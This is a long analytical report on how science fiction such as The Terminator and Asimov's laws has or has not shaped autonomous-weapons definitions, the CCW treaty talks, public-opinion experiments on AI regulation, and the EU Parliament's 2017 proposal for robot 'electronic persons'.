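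Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018. They argued that a weapon that needs no human supervisor lets a small group launch an essentially unlimited number, and called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They also said that mass production had begun. Their example, quoted in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), was the Switchblade, an American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan. Factories were producing Switchblades, but a soldier guides each one by video and decides what it hits, so the example supports the claim about production but not the one about autonomy.

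Russell based his case for a treaty on the example of chemical weapons. Recipes for them are easy to find, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every government from using them. But it has kept large quantities off the market, partly because companies must check who is ordering the ingredients. Russell thought the same could work for drones. He reasoned that a terrorist with a few dozen might as well steer them by hand, and only someone with tens of thousands would need autonomy, so a treaty that stopped mass production would prevent the worst case.

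The two sides agreed about much of the engineering. In a final piece for this exchange, excerpted in CNAS (2018), Scharre said that their disagreements were as much about politics and human institutions as about science. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to two recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and one with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker in the Red Sea. He predicted that such attacks would become more frequent, larger and more autonomous, though not on a scale that deserved to be called "mass destruction".

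The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of both positions. Governments did mass-produce small lethal drones. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones of all kinds in 2024, by its government's count. That goes against Scharre's first doubt and fits the opinion in Lawfare that such weapons would be easy to make in quantity. Scharre was right about defenses, which include jamming and nets over roads. People steered most of those drones, though Russell had predicted that human piloting would become impossible at far smaller numbers.

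The film's effect on the talks is hard to find. The 2017 meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking, which Russell called a small victory. In November 2021 the institute released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, two weeks before a major CCW conference. The sequel drew another two million views in about a week, but the conference, like the 2017 meeting, did not lead to negotiations. Russell had told Crowder in 2017 that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even, and had named Russia as the country most likely to obstruct one.

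### What counts as an autonomous weapon

If *The Terminator* influenced a rule, it most likely did so through the definition, which sets which weapons the rule covers. The strongest candidate is a British definition.

In March 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence issued a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of then choosing its own course of action. It classed a machine that follows rules, however complicated, as only "automated". According to the note, autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware". No such machine existed in 2011, so by this definition neither Britain nor any other country had autonomous weapons. At the Geneva meeting in 2015 some participants argued that existing systems already qualified as autonomous, while the United Kingdom said that autonomous weapons "do not and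 may never" exist, according to CNAS (2015).

The House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence criticized this definition in April 2018, in its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee called it "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the definition limited Britain's part in the international debate and made a shared definition harder to reach. The ministry answered that it had no plans to change the definition. In December 2023 another Lords committee was still asking the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons.

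The 2011 note also raises the question of whether the world was already on "an incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality". So the people who defined autonomy had the Terminator in mind and said so in an official document. By the first of the four tests of influence, that is better evidence than there is for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

The wording test suggests a source other than the film. Someone who had never seen it would recognize "higher level intent" as ordinary army language. British officers learn to tell subordinates what they want to achieve and leave the method to them, and the definition reads like a description of a good lieutenant. The definition also suited the ministry, which could truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons while continuing to develop drones and missiles with more and more automatic functions. The note based its definition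 on an imagined machine and left out the ones in production. We can't tell from the text whether the idea for that machine came from film, from staff college teaching or from a wish to avoid outside interference.

The Pentagon took a different approach in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator. A simple machine that finds and attacks targets on its own meets this definition even if it understands nothing, and so does one that an operator is watching and could stop. The directive did not ban such weapons. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review some designs.

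Crowder (2018), in *Don't fear the robopocalypse*, says Scharre led the group that drafted the directive. The group had been working since 2009, and the directive came out two days after *Losing Humanity*, so the campaign can't have shaped it. Scharre has distanced himself from Hollywood's depictions ever since. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, the host mentioned *The Matrix* and other films in which machines turn on their makers. Scharre replied that a human is always involved at some level, and that the real subject is "changing where the human is involved."

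The Geneva drafts follow the functional approach. Experts from the CCW countries have spent several years on a "rolling text", a draft that they revise at each session. A version from November 2024 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. In November 2026 JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cited UN guidance with nearly the same description. Neither description requires the machine to understand intent, as the British definition did with its science-fiction version of the weapon.

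### What armies use

The functional definition fits some weapons that have existed for decades. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it and explodes. The Israeli Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, detects enemy radar and dives on the source by itself. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but was not under the British one.

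In March 2021 UN experts who monitored the arms embargo on Libya reported that a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, had hunted retreating fighters the year before. They described it as a lethal autonomous weapon that could attack without a data link to its operator. They did not say that it had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said that an operator has to confirm each attack. To know which definition applied, a diplomat would have had to find out what the operator did that day, because the drone would look the same either way. Some operators in Ukraine further complicate the question by choosing a target by video and letting software guide the drone over the last few hundred metres, so that jamming can't save the target.

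None of the definitions covers software that suggests targets for a person to approve. After the approval, a fighter jet can drop an ordinary bomb on a human order. Reynolds mentions Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses algorithms to analyze data for military decisions, and a claim by the software company Palantir that its products inform targeting in Ukraine.

The best-known case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. If the officers' account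 is right, software played a large part in choosing who would die in a war that killed tens of thousands of people. Lavender still would not count as an autonomous weapon under US policy or in the Geneva talks, because a person approved each strike.

Reynolds blames the films for part of this blind spot, arguing that talk of Terminators draws attention to future super-intelligent machines and away from the mundane uses of AI in targeting and intelligence that already affect who lives and dies. This is a persuasive account of the public argument, since films are rarely about mundane software, but it explains the definitions less well. Lawyers had their own reason to draw the line at human approval, because the laws of war hold commanders responsible for attacks and a weapon that chooses targets alone threatens that arrangement most directly. Drafters in 2012 would probably have drawn the line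 in the same place without the Terminator films.

The trouble with the line is that a person can approve a target without judging it. "Meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross prefer, could cover more than "without intervention", since someone who approves a name every 20 seconds intervenes but may control very little. Campaigners have accordingly widened their case beyond the film's scenario. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, who warned after the November 2026 talks about autonomous weapons "including AI in the targeting cycle". Before the conference, Travers (2026) had also asked, in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, what the draft would do about the challenges of algorithmic warfare.

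### Thirteen years in Geneva

In October 2026 it seemed possible that negotiations would finally begin. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol (the CCW's term for an added treaty) in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days a year in 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October.

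Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks overran their deadline on Friday 20 November, with negotiators considering a non-binding deal. Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the final document, so on Saturday the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

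Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had reported its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one determined opponent could block the 98 supporters.

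The opponents' reasons had little to do with films. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to prohibitions, and that Russia said humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that rules must take account of states' defense interests. Both countries are developing these weapons, and Russia is fighting a war in which drones cause many of the deaths. These interests would give both countries reason to resist a treaty however the public pictured killer robots.

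Earlier weapons offer a rough test of this. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had photographs of maimed children and didn't need a film, yet the CCW countries could not agree to ban either weapon. Supporters negotiated treaties banning them elsewhere, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. In 1995 the CCW countries did ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, which resembled science fiction and which no army had used in battle. The United States had dropped its opposition shortly before. In these three cases, the attitude of the major military powers predicts the result, but the weapon's resemblance to science fiction does not.

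Fiction could still have helped the opponents of a treaty. As long as the British government could say that autonomous weapons might never exist, it had a respectable reason to postpone rules on them, and arguments over the definition took up several of the early sessions. But Britain was one country among many. By 2024 the drafters had agreed on a functional description that did not depend on robots with minds, and there was still no agreement on a treaty. The science-fiction label plausibly caused a delay of perhaps three to five years, mostly before 2012, when it kept humanitarian groups from starting a campaign. The consensus rule and the governments that used it account for most of the 13 years since 2013.

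Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks, as campaigners against landmines did, and write one that a majority could adopt. It would not bind countries that refused to join. The landmine campaigners accepted that limit in 1997 because they expected the stigma to affect even armies outside the treaty, and to some extent it did. A stigma on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce, because an observer can recognize a mine by sight but cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person chose its target.

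## Experiments on fiction and public support for AI rules

When campaigners against autonomous weapons adopted the name "killer robots", a writer in *Forbes* accused them of "scare tactics". Some opponents of AI regulation now complain more broadly that decades of films about murderous machines have turned people against AI, and say lawmakers should correct for this before pausing or licensing AI. Supporters of a ban who borrow film imagery also assume that films frighten people into wanting strict rules.

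For films to build public support for AI rules through fear, they must make people more afraid, and that fear must lead people to support a rule. Researchers have tested both steps, mostly on Americans. They have found little sign that a film reference changes what the general public wants, although fiction can shift some attitudes under some conditions.

### "Killer robots" and "autonomous weapons"

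Carpenter, whose interviews with campaigners had found that fiction did not cause their concern, also tested the public. In 2013 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 US citizens Carpenter's questions, with half asked about "autonomous weapons" and the other half asked the same question about "killer robots". Carpenter reported on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that a majority opposed the weapons, nearly 40 percent strongly, and that the wording made almost no difference. A majority also supported a campaign for a ban, whichever term the question used.

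That second result concerns a policy as well as a feeling, which is rare in this literature. But with 500 people in each half, the margin of error on a difference is about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. Carpenter also considered the opposite possibility, that a comic-book name would make people take the subject less seriously, and found no sign of that either. The science-fiction label that kept humanitarian organizations away before 2012 does not seem to have put off ordinary Americans.

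Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the films themselves in a study published in 2018. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several featuring killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. People who had just ticked *The Terminator* would probably still have it in mind when they reached the weapons questions, an effect psychologists call priming.

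Young and Carpenter summarized the results on the website Good Authority. Neither the label "killer robots" nor the film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but only the most devoted fans were more opposed when the film questions came first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

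### What viewing habits can show

The researchers randomly assigned who got the film questions first, so they can attribute any difference between the two halves to the order, but they did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines turn on their makers. An interest in technology could also lead the same person to watch *The Matrix* and to read about drone warfare. Either would make heavy viewers more opposed to autonomous weapons, even if no film had changed anyone's mind.

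The finding about order among the fans is more reliable because fans were randomly assigned to get the reminder or not, but it comes from a small group. Half of the sample also reported their viewing only after thinking about weapons, which may have affected how many films they remembered.

The finding of no overall effect is also limited, because a list of titles is a weak stimulus and nearly every American adult already knew about the Terminator. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of a reminder. A critic of regulation can still argue that the films had frightened both halves of the sample long before the survey. No survey of this kind can rule that out, because there is no comparable group of Americans who grew up without the films.

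But surveys suggest that frequent viewers of science fiction aren't wary of other inventions, as they would be if the genre had taught them to fear technology. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans and found that those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI image generators. A February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults found that frequent viewers were more likely to support developing technology to upload human minds to a computer. The series *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds trapped as household servants, so even grim stories may leave some viewers intrigued. These findings are also correlations, and people who like gadgets may simply watch more science fiction. The surveys also measured support for the technologies, which doesn't show what rules people would want for them.

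### What moves opinion on autonomous weapons

Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, looked for influences on public opinion other than films. Of respondents given no context, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they would or would not be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

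Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons was "contextual", and that it was too early to say that public opinion put them in breach of the Martens Clause. This provision in the laws of war appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Human Rights Watch had relied on it in *Losing Humanity*.

Carpenter objected on Duck of Minerva that people who hear only the advantages of a weapon will naturally like it more. Horowitz had not tested a robot that malfunctions or kills civilians. Carpenter also argued that conscience concerns what people think is right, which can differ from what they would accept for a military advantage. Surveys on torture have the same problem when they ask people to assume it works.

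Horowitz replied that the paper had never claimed to measure the public conscience. It left out weapons that perform worse than others because Carpenter's survey had already established public opposition, and the aim was to see whether favorable information could weaken it. That is a reasonable way to test whether opinion can move, but it doesn't show where opinion would settle in a real debate, in which opponents would describe the malfunctions. Both researchers accept that answers depend heavily on how the subject is presented.

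A later experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?*, compared possible reasons for this opposition. It gave 999 US citizens one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander must choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths. Participants said which drone they preferred.

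Most people were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but preferences shifted rapidly toward it when its risk of error was even slightly lower than that of the remote-controlled one. Naming a responsible commander did not increase support, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

Films are therefore most likely to influence opinion on these weapons through beliefs about accidents. The article suggests that "robocalyptic" popular culture may add to people's distrust of autonomous machines, but the experiment did not test this. Even if films do create the distrust, a single piece of contrary information outweighed much of it. But people may accept an error rate more easily in a hypothetical story than from a manufacturer. Choosing a drone for one mission also differs from deciding whether to support a treaty.

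### Pictures, clips and whole films

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest test of whether fiction makes people want to ban AI. In March 2020 the researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults, all of whom read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some read both statements. The researchers separately varied the pictures. One group saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 Marvel film. Others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots or no picture.

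Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". The researchers reversed the scores for the ban question and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4, where higher numbers mean more support for AI.

The pictures alone had no significant effect. The text had a small one, with an average score of 2.59 for the hopeful statement and 2.41 for the frightening one, but neither differed significantly from the average without a statement. Pictures and text together had a slightly larger effect. The average was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the film villains with the frightening text and highest (2.70) among those who saw the voice assistants with the hopeful text. Since 2 on this scale means neither support nor opposition, even the lowest-scoring group leaned slightly toward AI on average.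 The averages do not show how many people in each group wanted a ban.

A film is a much stronger stimulus than a picture seen for a few seconds. Markus Appel and co-authors showed some people a full-length movie with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a different film. The robot film gave viewers a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, which was linked to a greater willingness to use or buy one. So a whole film can change attitudes toward a technology, here by making it more attractive. The study measured consumers' intentions, not their views on rules.

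The best evidence that fiction can change a political attitude comes from stories about dictatorships. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 971 people, most of them students. Some participants read passages and watched clips from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes teenagers fight to the death on television. The control groups saw nothing beforehand. Other participants got *Divergent*, a similar dystopia, violent scenes from a *Fast and Furious* film, or a report on real protests in Thailand.

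All participants rated how justified various actions are against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Across the three experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating of violent protest from 0.21 to 0.27 and of armed rebellion from 0.20 to 0.27. Ratings of civil disobedience hardly changed. In the experiment that included the Thai protests, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest 0.07 higher than people who had seen the real protests.

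The effects were modest, and in the third experiment alone the differences from the control group were not statistically significant. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so the effects may have faded. *The Hunger Games* changed views on rebellion, which its heroes take part in, but it did not lower trust in politicians, although many people expect dystopian stories to do so. By analogy, a film about a rogue AI might make viewers more willing to approve of destroying the machine. That is very different from supporting safety audits or licenses, and the researchers did not ask participants about either.

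### Distant dangers

If films do make people afraid of AI, the danger they fear may seem too remote for them to demand a law. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

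The students could describe terrible futures in detail, but their good futures were vague or close to the present, with smart homes and robots that do the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this an imagination gap. Only two students thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six dismissed it entirely. Most thought films exaggerate a real problem, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more hopeful about AI.

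The interviews covered what people imagine and expect, not which policies they favored. Vicsek and Pinter worry that distant dangers weaken the motivation to act now, which would make films an obstacle to regulation. In the second round of interviews, held after ChatGPT came out, students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation and jobs.

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tested whether a story can make a remote danger feel close. They built a system that helps people write a fictional account of their own lives after some event. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to training grants. In another, with 894, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read an expert's story on the same subject, and others used the system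 to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Writing about their own lives made the risk feel closer to participants than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average) for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Although these effects were similar, support for the corresponding policies rose by 0.54 for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding. The increase for science funding was not statistically significant compared with the unrelated writing.

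Attitudes to science funding hardly moved among participants who already knew the subject well. Stories may therefore have the most influence on policies that people have barely considered, as was true of autonomous weapons for most people in 2013. As people gain their own experience of AI, films may influence them less. This is an extrapolation, since neither experiment concerned AI rules.

Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that a real incident can make AI risk seem plausible in a way that a film reference cannot. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions in which American conservatives and liberals rated messages about AI risk. The July messages cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August messages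 described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and catastrophic risk began to seem plausible to both groups. Participants then brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films.

One would expect this order of events if people use fiction to describe a danger they have already accepted. But the August script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, the groups were small, and there was no control group, so the break-in may not fully explain the result. More usefully, the July participants supported six proposals, including government testing of AI systems and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

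*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of survey answers, found that support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing EU regulation went far enough. This weakens the idea that people must be frightened before they want rules. But people who feared uncontrollable AI also tended to think regulation was insufficient, so a frightening film could still increase support indirectly. The analysis can't show whether the fear came first.

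### From public opinion to law

None of these studies measures whether changes in public opinion influence the people who write the rules. Opinion on autonomous weapons suggests they may not. Most Americans in Carpenter's 2013 survey opposed the weapons, as did about 61 percent of respondents in a later Ipsos poll in several countries, but governments have not agreed on a treaty.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on legislators, in which the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the organization. The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34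 percent and expert information increased it by 28 percent. The researchers judged the two equally effective.

Stories can therefore get a legislator's attention on a technical subject, though the facts did about as well. The stories came from a think tank's emails, so the result may not apply to famous films. Opening a link does not commit a legislator to anything, and the experiment did not track whether the offices later voted on or drafted a bill.

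## Asimov, Frankenstein and the proposal to make robots legal persons

In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, a story got some American legislators to click on a link. Members of the European Parliament went further and wrote several stories into a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law on who pays when a robot does damage. They adopted it on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

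The resolution opens with recitals, lettered paragraphs that give Parliament's reasons. Recital A mentions Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, the Czech writer whose 1920 play introduced the word "robot". In Recital T, Parliament treated the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders unless that would cause such harm, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

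Parliament's legal argument, in recital AF, is that when a robot takes autonomous decisions, the traditional rules no longer identify who must pay for the damage. Paragraph 59 lists six solutions for the Commission to examine, beginning with compulsory insurance like that for cars. The last, 59(f), is a special legal status "in the long run" for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The nearest model is the company, which the law treats as a person with its own money and debts.

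### Who proposed the electronic person

The idea of the electronic person has a documented origin among lawyers, despite all the fiction in the preamble. In 2012 a consortium of experts in law, engineering and philosophy began RoboLaw, a €1.9 million project funded mostly by the Commission. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, traces the project to robotics researchers and manufacturers, who said they could not judge their legal risks. According to Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014), the consortium presented its guidelines at a legal affairs session of the Parliament on 24 September 2014.

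Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg social democrat, heard about RoboLaw that autumn and later led the Parliament's work on robots. She told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* (2016) that RoboLaw "laid the cornerstone".

Andrea Bertolini, a private law professor in Pisa, explained the project's approach in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014). The team considered "robot" a word from science fiction with no technical meaning, so it studied driverless cars, prostheses, surgical robots and robot companions separately and did not try to extend or replace Asimov's laws. Bertolini argued that a machine remains a product even if it works unsupervised and learns. Only one that set its own goals might be something more, and he placed such machines in "the realm of science fiction". For robot companions, however, he suggested considering legal personhood "similarly to what is done today with corporations",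 as a way to organize payment that did not require believing the robot had a mind.

In Leaders League's 2018 interview *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)*, Delvaux credited the idea of making robots legal persons to Bertolini and to Alain Bensoussan, a Paris technology lawyer. This is good evidence that the idea did not come from fiction. Delvaux had studied Latin, Greek and French literature and worked as a teacher before entering politics, which may be enough to explain the reference to Pygmalion.

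### From the draft to the vote

Delvaux's first draft (2016) of the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* featured fiction more prominently than the text members adopted nine months later.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's Laws | Directed at makers and operators until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Directed at makers and operators, with no mention of self-awareness |
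| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within decades, and a challenge to "the survival of the species" | Possible in the long term |
| Compensation fund | Could also receive investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | Covers damage that insurance does not |
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations" | Are responsible for damage; no mention of rights |
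| Robots that learn | The more a robot can learn, the less responsible other parties are | The more a robot can learn, the more responsible its trainer is |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | The Commission chooses between strict liability and making the person who can best manage the risk responsible |

The last two changes matter most to an injured person. Under the draft, a company could have reduced its responsibility by selling a robot that learned more. Members reversed that, but they also dropped the draft's commitment to strict liability, which would have helped victims more than any change to the status of robots.

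Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, had reviewed the draft for Parliament's legal affairs committee. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), she wrote that Asimov had made his laws vague on purpose, because vague laws produce better plots. She also thought that applying the laws to engineers misread them, because Asimov had addressed them to robots. Members dropped the clause about self-awareness but kept the laws.

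By the wording test, recital T is the clearest mark that fiction has left on any official text in the cases so far. Members had to print Asimov's laws in a footnote because a reader who had never heard of him could not make sense of the recital without them. But none of the requests to the Commission depends on recital T, and deleting it would have left all six options in paragraph 59 unchanged.

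Asimov's laws came closer to becoming rules in an opinion from the civil liberties committee, printed in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The committee wanted principles that would forbid robots to kill or injure people and oblige them to obey humans. The adopted text calls for human control over intelligent machines at all times but contains no such laws for robots. The code of conduct in its annex treats humans as the responsible agents.

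Nevejans also worried that stories would turn the public against robots. She advised against the term "smart robot" because Europeans had grown up with tales like the Golem, while Japanese readers had the friendly Astro Boy. Members kept the term despite her advice. In a 2017 commentary for the University of Oxford, the philosopher Paula Boddington objected that Nevejans treated the fear as an obstacle to industry when it came from myth, but as justified when Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk expressed it. Boddington thought the old stories had identified the right problem, a creation that escapes its creator's control.

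### "Distorted by science fiction"

In spring 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter urging the Commission to reject electronic personhood. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed it at first. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), by one of the signatories, counts 257 signatories by 8 June. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* reports that the signatories called the idea "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and blamed sensational announcements in the press and a view of robots "distorted by science fiction".

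The robotics experts' technical objection was that Parliament overrated even the most advanced robots and misunderstood how they learn. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes this objection at more length. The experts denied that self-learning would make it impossible to prove who was liable. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person would suit robots. If Parliament took human beings as the model, robots might acquire rights that conflict with human rights. The company model would not fit either, because a company always has people who act for it.

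Nevejans had developed this last point in the 2016 study, arguing that electronic personhood fails in either of two cases. If a person acts on the robot's behalf, the new status adds complexity and achieves nothing. If no one does, a machine without a will of its own has to take part in legal life. Insurance and a fund would compensate victims more effectively without the new status.

Delvaux replied on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that Parliament had only asked the Commission to study the status and that the experts had read only part of the report. She preferred to hold responsible whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. In the Leaders League interview, she said the electronic person was meant to raise a fund for victims of accidents in which the robot's autonomy left nobody liable.

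Delvaux was right about the resolution's text. Paragraph 59(f) is one item on a list of things to study, and paragraph 56 says that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The letter's complaint about robots' rights fits the 2016 draft much better than the resolution.

But her reply did not address the objection to recital AF. Parliament defined autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions "independently of external control or influence". The signatory on RENFORCE Blog pointed out that even the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation that follows fixed rules, could be said to take decisions, and that somebody has to build every robot. Recital AF also uses "autonomous decisions" for two kinds of decision that Bertolini distinguishes. A machine that chooses how to move its arm makes its maker's responsibility harder to prove, but only a machine that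 chose its own aims would raise doubts about whether the maker was responsible at all.

Fiction may have encouraged that confusion, since Asimov's robots reason and deliberate. Nevejans asserted that supporters of personhood had a fanciful vision from novels and cinema, but she gave no evidence of what they had read or watched. Her own study also contains fanciful scenarios, in which a care robot demands a salary and conscious robots supplant humanity through natural selection.

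The press preferred the stories. Three weeks after the date of the draft, Fortune ran a Reuters report headlined *Robots Could Soon Be Classified as ‘Electronic Persons’ in Europe* (2016). Oxford Martin School's *Law-abiding robots?* found the draft "far more sedate" than the coverage. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry* suggested that people enjoy imagining disasters with Skynet or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, more than thinking about robot insurance. The roboticist Alan Winfield called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist" (*Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics*). So the attention went to the least practical of the six options, although the insurance and the fund were the parts that would have paid victims.

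On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her, that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer drove, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber settled with her family within two weeks. In this real case, there were several people and companies to blame, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

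### One fall, three sets of rules

Suppose a care home uses a robot to lift residents out of bed, and the robot adjusts its movements with experience. After eight months it drops a resident, who breaks her hip. Her medical costs and other losses come to €60,000. The records show that the robot had begun to lift faster, but not why.

Under the 1985 product liability directive, the maker of a defective product must pay even if it was careful, but the resident has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Recital AH describes the directive as covering only manufacturing defects. Nevejans correctly read it as also covering poor safety systems and missing warnings. A lifting robot that drops people is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, so the resident has a reasonable case if she can afford an expert to examine the software.

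The maker has two promising defenses. It can argue that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the robot, because the robot learned the fault at the home. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time. If either argument succeeds, she has to sue the home under national law, which often means proving negligence. If the staff followed the manual, she may get nothing. The gap that worried Parliament therefore exists even when the robot is not self-aware.

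If the robot is an electronic person with a fund, the resident claims against the robot, which she identifies by its number in an EU register, and the fund pays. The money comes from the maker, the owner and other contributors, the same parties she would otherwise have sued. She no longer has to work out which of them was at fault. This is a substantial advantage, but it comes from the fund, which paragraph 59 also lists as an option without personhood.

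Personhood matters mainly when the compensation fund can't cover a claim. If an injured woman is due €60,000 and the fund holds €40,000, she is still owed €20,000, because Parliament wanted no limit on compensation for injuries. But the robot has no other assets, the contributors may have limited their liability by paying in, and the resolution names nobody else to pay the rest. Delvaux acknowledged a related criticism from consumer groups, that companies might take bigger risks if they were no longer accountable for their products.

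The 2024 product liability directive replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a robot sold earlier stays under the old rules. Software now counts as a product. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury, and a robot dropping a resident probably qualifies. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the resident needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

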